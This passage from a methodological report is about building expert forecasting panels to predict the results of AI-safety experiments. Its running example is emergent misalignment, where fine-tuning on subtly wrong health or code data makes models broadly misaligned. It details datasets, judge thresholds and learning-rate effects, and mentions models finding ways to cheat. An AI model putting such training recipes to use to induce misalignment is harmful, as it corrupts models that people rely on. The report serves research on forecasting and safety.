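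This predicts which prompts will get bad answers from a model that has had harmful training, which is a narrower task than foreseeing the whole phenomenon in 2025. But an expert who knows about it would have a real advantage in forecasting a new experiment of this type. Evans thinks that researchers are probably getting better at predicting misalignment, while models are also learning subtler things from their data and finding cleverer ways to cheat. A panel's record on last year's safety experiments could therefore understate or overstate how well it would forecast new ones.

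### Models that predict their own behaviour

Without special preparation, models are poor at predicting how training will change them. When Chen and colleagues asked models to forecast the effects of their own training, the models did worse than chance. Hunter and colleagues' models predicted the direction of a change correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was forecasting changes in other models.

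Researchers have also tried to train this ability. They made 100 datasets of subtly harmful advice, each on a different subject, such as careers or finance, and fine-tuned copies of a small model on them. Then they showed the original model a few examples from one dataset, asked it a question on another subject, and trained it to give the answer that the copy fine-tuned on that dataset had given. They used half of the subjects for training and the other half for testing.

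A four-billion-parameter model learned to predict how harmful the copies' answers would be, and did better than an untrained model that saw the same examples. A model an eighth of that size failed to beat simple baselines. In a separate test, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to predict how training a model on one trivial preference, such as a dream job, would affect its other preferences.

These cases were fairly easy, because anyone who has seen a few examples of harmful advice spreading from one subject to another can guess the rest. The researchers also wanted to test stranger effects, such as models taking on the identity of a historical figure, but could not reproduce them in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their test set therefore contained too few results that a sensible person would have predicted wrongly, and the method remains untested on such results.

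### Tests of research taste

Organisers who can't find enough pending safety experiments would get an unreliable test of experts' judgment if they instead asked which of two research proposals is better and rewarded the experts who agreed with their peers. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, score 135 proposals written by an AI model. One researcher's scores correctly predicted which of two proposals another researcher would prefer 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

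Having researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs did not improve agreement overall. Afterwards, their agreement with people outside the pair was 49%, and it reached 68% only for post-discussion judgments that the researcher reported making with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a clear gap between the two proposals' scores, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%. AI models scored between 41% and 60% on the same pairs of proposals. Because these pairs were chosen for being clear, the 77% can't be used to estimate how often researchers would agree about an ordinary pair.

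Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a researcher who disagrees with everyone else may still be right. Most of the people surveyed about emergent misalignment shared the same wrong expectation, and weights based on agreement would have favoured them. Judging a proposed experiment is also different from predicting its result, since an experiment is often most worth running when nobody can be sure of the outcome.

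Guessing which experiments a paper contains is a separate skill. Researchers tested it by showing AI models the main claim of each of four safety papers, hiding the follow-up experiments, and letting the models propose up to 64 of their own. Together, the models proposed all eight of the hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another.

A proposal counted as a match even if the model predicted the opposite of what the paper had found, so a forecaster could get full marks by naming every experiment while being wrong about every result. To turn such a paper into seed questions, an organiser would have to give the experts the list of planned experiments before the experiments are run and ask them to predict the numerical results.

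## How to find pending experiments and write the questions

Suppose an organiser's seed question about emergent misalignment is "Will fine-tuning on bad medical advice make the model misaligned?" Nobody could score the answers fairly, because the question doesn't name the model, several datasets fit the words "bad medical advice", and experts could disagree about how many harmful answers make a model misaligned.

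There are few established practices for writing better questions. While developing the Social Science Prediction Platform, its managers at Berkeley noted in BITSS's *Forecasting Social Science Results* that forecasters of research results had no common standards. Researchers have since tested some parts of question writing, mainly how the answer format affects forecasts and how counting rules affect a measured result. The advice below about commissioning experiments, using AI assistants and discarding questions is based mostly on reasoning.

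### Where to get the experiments

| Source | Wait for the result | Cost to the panel | Risk that an expert already knows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered trial | Often a year or more | Very low | Very low until data arrive |
| Finished but unpublished study | Weeks or months | Very low | High |
| Replication | Usually months | Low, unless the panel pays for it | Low, though the original result is public |
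| Small experiment commissioned for the panel | Weeks | The full cost of the experiment | Low if few people see the result |

In a preregistered trial, researchers file their plan before they collect data. Nobody can leak a result that doesn't exist yet, but forecasters may wait a long time for it. For example, the Social Science Prediction Platform closed its survey about Trip.com's leave policy on 30 April 2026, the day before the trial began, and the trial runs until the end of April 2027. After a wait that long, the results of an AI trial would describe outdated models.

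Registered reports are the best trials of this kind, because a journal provisionally accepts them before there are any results, so a dull result is about as likely to be published as a striking one. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, used three registered reports to compare ways of asking for forecasts. Few such studies concern AI, though. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *SSPP Archive* lists well over a hundred surveys, including one on AI sycophancy and decision-making, but most are about economics and social policy.

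Questions about finished studies resolve sooner. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* allows researchers to collect forecasts after the data are in, provided nobody has examined the results. Once the team has looked, co-authors, reviewers and anyone who heard a talk may know the answer. The team may also have offered the study because its results were surprising, which would favour experts who always predict surprising results.

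Replications come with a clear description of what the researchers will do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) presents a benchmark for emergent misalignment and proposes using it to recheck published findings. A panel could collect forecasts before anyone runs those checks. These questions would partly test how well an expert judges whether to trust the original paper, which is a useful skill but not quite the same as predicting a new experiment.

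The organiser can also pay a small team to run experiments for the panel, control every setting and keep the results private. Fine-tuning experiments are small enough for this. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained each model in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* on 5,400 examples in 43 steps. Trials with people can cost much more, and the novices' laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. A panel on how training changes models could therefore commission experiments for most of its questions, but a panel on AI-assisted attacks would mostly have to wait for other people's trials. No published panel seems to have commissioned its own experiments yet.

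The medical question suits a commissioned experiment, so the rest of the procedure assumes one.

### Fix the list before anyone sees a result

The organiser should write down a rule for choosing experiments, apply it, and commit to scoring everything it selects. Domingues and colleagues chose their models similarly. From each of four families of open models, they took the newest release that met fixed conditions on size and type, then added four older models to cover a range of sizes. One model selected by the rule, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed after any of 13 kinds of harmful training. Someone choosing models for their interesting results would probably have left it out.

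The organiser can use a public registry to prove when they made the list. The AEA RCT Registry's *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (2020) records that DellaVigna and colleagues submitted the plan for their own study on 26 December 2019 and that it became public on 3 January 2020. The registry also keeps each entry's history, so readers can check for later changes. If publishing the questions early would give experts time to research them, the organiser can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the list.

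The team running the experiments shouldn't see the forecasts until it has finished. A team that knows experts expect a large effect might keep adjusting the training until it finds one. *Were those experiment results really so predictable?* (Counts, 2019) reports that the prediction platform's founders planned to guard against this by giving researchers the forecasts only after they had gathered their data.

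### What the experts need to know

Each question needs an information pack. For a social-science study, the platform's guide recommends one or two pages on the participants, the sample size, how researchers assign people to groups, what each group receives, and the timing. The pack should then explain how the researchers measure the outcome. Experts should be able to keep it open in another window while they answer. DellaVigna and colleagues also gave forecasters the average and spread of the outcome in a comparison group.

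A pack about an AI experiment must also identify the exact model and training data. Domingues and colleagues list five datasets of wrong medical or health advice, each with about 6,000 to 33,000 examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a medical dataset with only 1,247 harmful examples.

Some of these datasets contain blatant errors and others subtle ones. Domingues and colleagues used the most blatant versions, expecting them to be the most likely to cause misalignment. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong advice. If the pack doesn't say which version the team will use, experts will assume different ones, and their scores will partly depend on who guessed the right version.

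An expert also needs to know the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and the length of the training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late in training, after a model had learned most of the task. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, about three-quarters of the misalignment disappeared. The pack should also describe the format of the examples, since Li and colleagues found that it changes the effect even when the content stays the same.

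An error in the pack can make a question useless. If the pack described training on blatant errors but the team trained on subtle ones, the experts who knew the literature best could be the most misled. Even in a careful study by METR, forecasters received a wrong figure for the programmers' experience with Cursor. To catch such errors, a panel can have each research team approve the description of its study before the survey opens, as DellaVigna and colleagues did. For a commissioned experiment, the organiser can also check the pack against the configuration file that will run the training.

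If someone finds an error in a question before the results exist, the organiser can send a correction and let everybody answer again. Once the results exist, it is fairest to drop the question.

The platform recommends surveys of 10 to 15 minutes. At that length, 20 separate experiments would take an expert about three to five hours. Asking several questions about the same pack saves reading time, but the answers then give less independent evidence about the expert.

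### Deciding exactly what number to ask for

In most work on emergent misalignment, another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30 for alignment. *Semantic Containment* counts an answer as coherent if its coherence score is above 50, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also accepts exactly 50.

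This detail belongs in the question because it can affect the result. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored the same set of answers with different judges, and with boundary scores either counted or left out, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Judges probably give many round numbers, so a lot of answers could fall exactly on a boundary. An expert who forecast 5% could look excellent or poor depending on these scoring choices, even though the model's behaviour was the same.

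Questions also need to state other counting rules. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) counts refusals as aligned and excludes answers that are just unrelated code. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tried thresholds from 50 to 90 and found that the rates changed but the pattern before and after fine-tuning did not. So the wording must be precise in a question about how much misalignment will rise, but can be somewhat loose in one about whether it will rise.

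The choice of test questions can matter as much as the judge. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment picked their eight best-known questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. A separate set of 48 preregistered questions gave a much lower rate of misalignment. The 48 are the better choice for a seed question because nobody selected them for their results.

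One training run is not enough to settle a question either. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code. Two became significantly misaligned both times, but another three did only once. If the seed question had covered a single run of one of those three, the answer could have depended on chance.

Since the question asks for the measured result and not the true effect, experts should widen their ranges to allow for noise. If an expert's uncertainty about the long-run average has a standard deviation of u, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of v, then her forecast for the average of n runs should have a standard deviation of

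√(u² + v²/n).

Suppose u is 6 percentage points and v is 8. For one run the formula gives 10 points, so if her uncertainty is roughly normal, her 5% and 95% values should be about 16 points either side of her median. For an average of five runs it gives 7 points, and the values should be about 12 points either side. An expert who forgets about the noise would put them about 10 points either side in both cases. The pack should give the number of runs and remind experts to account for the noise.

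The organiser should ask for the rate in each group as well as the difference between them. One expert might expect 25% misaligned answers after bad advice and 20% after good advice, while another expects 6% and 1%. They agree about the difference but disagree widely about how often fine-tuned models misbehave. The difference needs its own three values, because subtracting the two groups' 5% values doesn't give the 5% value of the difference. The difference is smallest when the first group's rate is unexpectedly low and the second group's is unexpectedly high.

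### The rewritten question

With these details settled, the vague question becomes:

> A research team will fine-tune Qwen3-32B five times on 6,000 subtly wrong answers to health questions, and five times on correct answers to the same questions. Each run makes one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001. The team will ask each of the ten models all 48 preregistered questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, repeating each question 20 times, with reasoning mode off. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct will score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers with a coherence score of 50 or more count as coherent, and coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 count as misaligned. Refusals count as coherent and aligned. What percentage of coherent answers will be misaligned, averaged over the five runs, (a) after training on wrong answers and (b)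 after training on correct answers? (c) What will (a) minus (b) be, in percentage points? Forecasters give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each. Forecasts close on 15 January 2027, training starts on 18 January, and the team will publish the result by 26 February.

The pack would name the data files and give the remaining settings and the judge's exact instructions. Llama is a convenient judge because anyone can download and keep it, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. Llama also agreed with a human annotator about as well as the GPT models Domingues and colleagues considered as judges.

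Before the survey opens, somebody outside the project should look for outcomes that would leave the question's answer unclear. The forecasting site Metaculus has volunteer moderators review proposed questions before publication, according to its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. A panel could go further and ask two reviewers how the question should be answered under awkward hypothetical outcomes, such as a run that crashes halfway or a judge that returns no score for some answers. If the reviewers disagree, the question needs more work.

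### Collecting the forecasts

The best evidence on answer formats comes from a 2020 study by DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, who randomly varied the format in which 106 people made 772 predictions about development programmes. Average forecasts were about the same whether people typed a number or moved a slider, and whether they answered in ordinary units or standard deviations. Showing them an example with a small effect beforehand, rather than a larger one, also made no clear difference.

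The length of the slider did affect forecasts. The average was 0.12 when the slider ran from −0.5 to 0.5 standard deviations and 0.21 when it ran from −1 to 1. Only one person with the short slider chose its maximum, so cutting off high forecasts doesn't alone explain the difference. People may have taken the range as a hint about plausible answers. For the medical question, experts should therefore type percentages, with the natural limits of 0 and 100 for each group. The survey can reject a 95% value below the median. DellaVigna and colleagues tested single best guesses, so we don't know whether formats affect 5% and 95% values in the same way.

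Experts who have never given quantile forecasts should try one or two practice questions before the scored ones. A good pair would be one experiment with a large effect and one with almost none, so that the practice doesn't teach experts to expect either. For example, Domingues and colleagues found that Ministral-3-14B changed more than any other model they trained, while Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment rate barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.7%. After each practice forecast, the survey should immediately show the answer and which of the expert's four intervals it fell into.

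Practice shows whether an expert has understood the format, but it may not improve her forecasts. *Forecasting Training Survey* (Barker, Karger and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict how much different kinds of training would improve forecasting accuracy. It offered a fixed payment, awarded by lottery, for forecasts within set bounds. A panel shouldn't copy that payment rule, because it rewards an accurate best guess but gives experts no reason to state their 5% and 95% values honestly.

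### Insiders and AI assistants

The platform's surveys normally end by asking whether respondents have done research on the topic or in the same setting, which measures expertise. A panel also has to ask whether an expert helped to design, run or fund the experiment, and whether she has seen or heard anything about its result. It should ask these questions when she submits her forecast and again after publication, when she can say whether she saw a draft or heard about the result in conversation before the deadline.

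If an expert already knew the result, that question should be dropped for her, but she should stay on the panel. Someone who helped plan the experiment but saw no data may know things that the pack leaves out, so the safest choice is to record her forecast but not use it to set her weight. The experts should also answer without seeing one another's forecasts. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *FAQ* gives this as a reason for using surveys instead of a market, where people would see others' guesses before making their own.

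The platform's survey guide has no rule on AI assistants, so a panel has to make its own. A ban is hard to enforce, but without one, scores partly measure the model. A panel can avoid this choice by collecting two forecasts. The expert first answers alone, then sees a forecast from a model the organiser has chosen and can revise her answer. The first answer sets her weight if she will answer the target question unaided, and the second sets it if she will have the model's help. This takes longer and still relies on honesty about the first answer, but it seems the best choice for a panel that has the time, because it would show how much the expert and the model each contribute.

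### When to discard a question

Many experiments never produce a usable answer, or produce one too late. About a third of the forecasting projects that DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed still had no results in July 2025. A panel that needs 15 results and expects two-thirds of its experiments to produce them in time should start with about 23 experiments. It would need about 28 to have a better than 90% chance of getting at least 15 results, assuming that the experiments succeed or fail independently. Commissioned experiments should produce results in time more often, because the organiser controls the schedule.

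The rules for discarding a question must go in the question file before forecasts open. For the medical question, reasonable rules would be:

- At least four of the five runs in each group must finish. The team may restart a run that crashes, but only with the same settings.
- The question is void if the team changes the model, the data, the test questions or the judge.
- The question is void if more than half of the answers in either group are incoherent.
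- The question is void if the team has not published a result by 30 April 2027.

The rule on incoherent answers exists because fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to write coherently. Across Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. If most answers drop out of the calculation, the remaining ones may be unusual, and the rate no longer measures what the experts thought they were forecasting.

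A failed run is harder to define. Qwen3.8-27B's training seemed to work technically, but in the two cases Domingues and colleagues checked, the model had not learned the behaviour in its training data. They suspect that their training method barely affected this model because of its unusual design. Some people would call that a failed run, and others would call it a real finding of no effect.

The organiser can decide in advance which runs count as failed, using a check that doesn't involve the outcome. For example, the organiser could require each model trained on wrong answers to give wrong advice on at least half of a set of new health questions, and count any model that doesn't as a failed run. A model that passes has learned what the team tried to teach it, so its result counts even if it behaves perfectly on everything else. Experts need to know about the check because it removes some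 of the cases in which the effect would be close to zero.

A surprising result is never a reason to discard a question. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should apply the rules for discarding questions, preferably before learning the result. The rules should also cover data that the researchers later call unreliable, as METR did with its second experiment on programmers.

### Baselines for every question

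The organiser should record three simple forecasts beside the experts' answers. This step is among the best supported, because *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* found that experts often failed to beat such forecasts.

The **no-effect** baseline predicts that both groups will have the same rate of misaligned answers, which may be above zero. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular artistic tastes and one of toilet-related answers. Afterwards, 5.9% and 4.5% of its coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. An expert who forecasts 0% for the group trained on correct answers may therefore be too optimistic.

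The last comparable result can serve as a baseline even if it comes from a different experiment, because a baseline only has to be a reasonable guess with a wide range around it. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which medical training led to misalignment rates of about 42% in Qwen3-32B and 0% to 9% in a model with eight billion parameters. The first figure is for the same model as the pending experiment, but the experiment was different. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* rules out any comparison between rates from different question sets or judge runs, which is sensible for a scientific claim but too strict for a baseline.

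Running the same procedure on another model first would give a closer comparison, but even a model of similar size may respond differently. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-31B changed less than half as much as Qwen3-32B.

The organiser should record the exact version of the AI model that answers alongside the experts, the prompt it receives and all its answers, including any from repeated attempts.

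Each baseline needs 5%, 50% and 95% values, and the range around the no-effect forecast should allow for variation between repeated runs. The registered file containing the questions should also include all three forecasts, because once the result is out, it is easy to pick an earlier experiment that makes the experts look very good or very bad.

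## Scoring the answers when outcomes are noisy and share a study

Once the results are out, the organiser counts how many answers fell into each of an expert's four intervals and uses Cooke's formula to turn the counts into a calibration score. The score can be misleading if several questions come from one study or if the measured results are noisy.

### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions about AI experiments. A's ranges are about right. B expects large effects, so most results are lower than she predicted. In this table, s is the share of results that fall in an interval, and p is the share expected to fall there.

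| Interval | p | Results for A | A: s ln(s/p) | Results for B | B: s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 5 | 1.151 |
| 5% value to median | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 3 | −0.122 |
| Median to 95% value | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 0.044 | 10 | 0.867 |

Multiplying the totals by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89 for A and 17.35 for B. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time and 17.35 about 0.06% of the time, so A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.0006. If A and B are equally informative, A gets about 1,400 times B's weight.

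Almost all of B's penalty comes from the five results below her 5% values. These are strong evidence that she expects too much if they came from five unrelated experiments, but may show little more than a single mistake if they all came from one disappointing trial.

### Questions from the same trial

The novices' laboratory trial shows why results from one study tend to be correlated. The same people attempted every task in the same laboratory with the same AI models, so a clumsy group would have lowered the success rates on every task. Some tasks also depended on others, since participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus.

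An expert's errors on questions from the same study are only partly linked. Hong and colleagues found that growing cells was easier for novices than they had expected, while assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder. An expert could therefore have been too pessimistic about growing cells and too optimistic about assembling DNA.

Calleo proposes a correction that replaces the number of questions, N, with an effective number, N divided by a "design effect". For questions grouped by study, the design effect is

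1 + h(ρ) · (1/N) · Σ n(n − 1),

where the sum runs over the studies and n is the number of questions from each. ρ measures how strongly results from the same study tend to fall in the same part of an expert's ranges. The factor h(ρ) allows for the scoring's use of only four intervals. It rises from 0 when ρ is 0 to 1 when ρ is 1, and is about 0.37 when ρ is 0.7.

With ρ at 0.7 and the same counts for A and B as before, the formula gives these scores:

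| Source of the ten questions | Effective number | A's score | B's score | A's score divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten studies, one question each | 10 | 0.83 | 0.0006 | 1,400 |
| Five studies, two each | 7.3 | 0.88 | 0.005 | 170 |
| Two studies, five each | 4 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 13 |
| One study, ten questions | 2.3 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 4 |

In the third row, B's score has risen above the usual 0.05 threshold, although her forecasts are no better. A still looks like the better choice, but the evidence is no longer strong enough to ignore B. Asking more questions about the same trial barely helps. With ρ at 0.7, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.7 independent questions.

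Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters in their biosecurity survey on 12 questions linked to one trial. Under Cooke's scoring, those 12 would count as about 2.4 independent questions if ρ were 0.7, or 5.6 if it were 0.3. Nobody has estimated ρ for that trial, but even 5.6 questions is little evidence for choosing the best 15 of 77 people.

Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts who answered related questions. With ten questions, up to 14% of the experts scored below 0.05, compared with 3% when the questions were independent. With 100 related questions, up to 68% did, because each extra question seemed to add evidence but mostly repeated what the others had shown.

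Calleo also rescored 45 published expert panels. With an assumed design effect of 2, the share of experts with scores below 0.05 fell from 75% to 53%, and the expert with the most weight changed in 9% of the panels. Three of the panels, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and growth, asked about similar quantities in several regions and periods. Each panel's 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to an estimated 11 to 13 independent ones, though other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 8 to 15.

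The correction can't show why B was wrong. If every result in a trial is lower than she expected, she may be habitually optimistic, or the trial may have had an unusual problem that no sensible forecaster would have foreseen. As Calleo points out, one set of results can't fully separate these explanations, so the organiser needs her forecasts on other trials.

Corrected scores didn't produce better combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations either, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected score penalized every expert too much, but it still penalized the worst experts most. Spreading the weight more widely made a bigger difference. Without a cutoff, every expert got some weight, and the error on new questions was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. With the cutoff that scored best on the seeds, one or two experts usually got nearly all the weight, and the combined forecasts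 were little or no better than with equal weights.

A panel of AI experts could therefore use the correction mainly to judge how informative its scores are, and spread the weight across experts unless the evidence for one of them is very strong. If the organiser sets weights using some seed questions and tests them on others, all the questions from one trial should go into the same group. Otherwise the test will credit experts for being right about that trial, which the weights already reflect.

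### Noise in the measured result

Even a question from a separate study can give a misleading score, because the measured result differs from the true effect by chance. In the laboratory trial, four of 77 people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 succeeded without it (6.6%).

Suppose 10% of a very large group of similar novices would have succeeded with AI. A group of 77 would still produce four or fewer successes about one time in ten. An expert who gave 8%, 10% and 12% as her three values would have been right about novices in general but would have missed the measured result.

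Her range should have covered the results that a group of 77 could easily produce. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the group would have between 4 and 12 successes about 91% of the time, so suitable 5% and 95% values would be 4.5% and 16%. If she was unsure about the true rate and thought it was probably between 4% and 17%, her range for the measured rate should have been about 2.5% to 20%.

Noise is a bigger problem for questions about the difference between two groups, because both groups' results vary. Suppose the true rates were 7% without AI and 10% with it. In about one trial in six, the AI group would still do worse by at least as much as in the real trial. An expert who knew both true rates should have given a range of about −4 to 10 percentage points for the difference.

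The ratio of the two groups' success rates would have been a particularly weak seed question, because its confidence interval included both no effect and the 2.3-fold increase implied by the panel's median forecasts. The AI group's success rate was a much better test. It fell so far below the panel's median forecast that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

According to Hong and colleagues, the researchers chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Before using a trial as a seed, an organiser should work out how noisy its result would be if far fewer people succeeded than expected.

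Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Suppose an event has a true probability of 30%, and one expert says 30% while another says 10%. The second expert gets the better Brier score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time (0.01 against 0.09). The first expert's advantage shows only over many questions.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this problem by asking about simulated worlds that the researchers can run many times. They can then score a forecast f against the event's true probability q as (f − q)². In the example above, the first expert would score 0 and the second 0.04. Researchers can't rerun an eight-week laboratory trial hundreds of times, but an organiser who commissions small fine-tuning experiments can average several runs to approximate q.

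When a study reports a standard error, the organiser can at least estimate how much of the forecasters' error is noise. Vivalt does this for AI forecasts of economic experiments by calculating the average of

(forecast − measured effect)² − (standard error)².

For GPT-6 Astra, the mean squared error was 0.021 before this adjustment and 0.015 after it, although the second figure covers only questions with a known standard error. The adjustment gives a fairer measure of a panel's accuracy, but it can't correct the ranking of experts who answered the same questions, because it subtracts the same amount from each expert's error.

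### The S-score

Cooke's calibration score counts only the interval a result falls into. The **S-score**, also called pinball loss, measures how far the result is from the expert's values. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) gives the formula. If an expert's value for probability α is q and the result is x, the loss is

α(x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − α)(q − x) if x is below it.

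The S-score is the average of the losses for the expert's three values, and lower is better. If an expert said 4.5%, 10% and 16% for the AI group's success rate and the result was 5.2%, her losses would be 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.4 and 0.05 × 10.8 = 0.54, so her S-score would be about 1.0. If her 5% value had been above the result, each percentage point of that error would have added 0.95 to her loss for that value instead of 0.05.

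Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, describe the S-score as strictly proper, so experts do best by stating the quantiles they believe. This is an advantage over Cooke's score, but the two can rank experts in opposite orders. Suppose A and B gave the following forecasts, in percentage points:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% values | 15 points either side of the median | 4 points either side of the median |
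| Distance of results from the median | 8 points on eight questions, 18 on two | 2 points on five questions, 6 on five |
| Results in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 5, 3, 2, 0 |
| Cooke's calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0006 |
| Average S-score | 2.4 | 1.1 |

B's medians were much closer to the truth, so she has the better S-score. A scores much higher under Cooke's method, because B's ranges missed half of the results. B's narrower ranges would raise her informativeness score, but not nearly enough to offset her calibration score.

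B is more useful if the panel mainly needs a best estimate, especially if the organiser can correct her tendency to guess too high. A's ranges are much safer to rely on for judging how bad things could plausibly get.

Nane and Cooke (2023) argue in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* that scores calculated question by question are generally unfit for evaluating experts. They imagine two weather forecasters who each give probabilities of rain of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, using each probability on 100 days. For the first, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it never rains when she gives a probability below 50% and always rains when she gives a higher one. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the second is badly miscalibrated, yet the second would get the better Brier score (0.08 against 0.17, where lower is better).

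Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella is right to choose the second forecaster, because anyone who knows her habit can predict the rain perfectly from her forecasts. But the organiser of an AI panel has to use an expert's probability of catastrophe without ever seeing how such forecasts turn out. Calibration matters more to the organiser, because a stated 5% that really means 0% would be seriously misleading.

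The S-score also depends mostly on the expert's median, which accounted for about four-fifths of the total loss in the success-rate example. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a study of electricity demand, notes this drawback and adds that the scores for extreme quantiles vary too much to be used for comparing forecasting systems. A panel concerned with rare disasters would therefore learn little from S-scores about whether an expert's extreme values are any good.

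S-scores for different questions also come in different units. *Measuring Judgment Quality* handles this by ranking forecasters on each question and averaging the ranks. That stops one question from dominating, but it treats narrow and huge wins alike. Neither ranks nor raw S-scores account for related questions, since ten answers about one trial are not fully independent.

### Signs that the ranking is unreliable

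The simplest check is to leave out one question at a time and see whether the ranking changes. With ten questions, it often will. If one of A's results had fallen below her 5% value instead of just above her median, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. A second would have lowered it to just under 0.05.

In *AI-augmented predictions*, people made forecasts with help from one of two AI assistants, one designed to give good forecasting advice and the other noisy advice. One question had a large effect on the results. Without it, the better assistant raised accuracy by 41% and the noisy one by 29%, and the researchers call for more work on whether that pattern is robust. Vivalt likewise found that a few papers accounted for much of the AI models' squared error. A panel should therefore repeat the check while leaving out one whole study at a time.

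If there are enough studies, the organiser can split them into two groups and compare the experts' rankings in each. A real difference in skill should show up in both. *Measuring Judgment Quality* found that in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, people's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 on average with their accuracy in the next. That measure also rewarded answering more questions, so part of the correlation probably reflects diligence. The organiser of an AI panel with a dozen seed questions should expect much less stability, but a correlation near zero between the two groups would be a good reason not to use the weights.

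Another warning sign is that an expert usually errs in the same direction. Nane and Cooke measure this "location bias" as the gap between 50% and the share of results above the expert's medians. B's gap is 30 percentage points, because only two of her ten results were above her medians. A calibrated expert would have a gap at least that large about 11% of the time with ten independent questions, and more often if the questions came from one trial.

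The S-score is poor at revealing a habit of erring in one direction. If an expert's ranges are symmetric, ten forecasts that are each 5 points too low get the same total score as five that are 5 points too low and five that are 5 points too high. The organiser should therefore check the direction of the errors separately.

A useful test for the whole panel is to rank the experts from lowest forecast to highest and compare that order with their ranking by accuracy. In the laboratory trial, the two orders matched for the three groups of forecasters, so the accuracy ranking can't separate skill from a habit of giving low numbers.

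A further check is to compare the panel with a baseline that always predicts no effect. If the baseline beats nearly everyone, the experts with the most weight may just be those whose forecasts were closest to no effect. Good forecasters can beat it by a wide margin. In Vivalt's sample of papers released since May 2026, the baseline's mean squared error was 0.040, nearly twice GPT-6 Astra's. Noise adds to both errors, which makes the baseline look relatively better. On the questions with standard errors, the baseline's error was about 2.6 times Astra's after the adjustment for noise.

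A single win for the baseline over the panel in a small trial is weak evidence, but repeated wins across separate studies suggest that the panel's knowledge is not helping it predict these experiments. The organiser should decide before seeing any scores what to do if the ranking fails these checks, and the obvious choice is to give every expert equal weight.

Reading the experts' written reasons could still help screen out the weakest forecasters. In *Measuring Judgment Quality*, readers' average ratings of a person's explanations correlated with that person's accuracy at 0.33 to 0.40. But the readers rated longer explanations higher, and in the geopolitical tournament length was almost unrelated to a forecast's accuracy.

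## Whether experimental outcomes make better test questions than trend facts

Cooke's formulas apply equally to both kinds of seed question, but the choice between them can change which experts get the most weight. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how well the two kinds identify good judges within the same panel. The arguments for either kind therefore rest on inference from studies that used only one.

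### Six points of comparison

| | Trend facts | Experimental outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the target | Close if the target is a date or a level of ability | Close if the target is what AI, or a safeguard, would change |
| Chance that the expert already knows the answer | Low for a future figure, though company staff may have seen it | Very low before the data arrive, high for a finished study |
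| Delay | Weeks or months | Weeks for a small fine-tuning experiment, often a year or more for a trial with people |
| Number of independent items | Dozens of figures, but many rise and fall together | Many machine-learning experiments, very few trials with people |
| Noise | Usually small | Large in small trials, smaller if the team can average several runs |
| Judgment tested | Extrapolation | Cause and effect |

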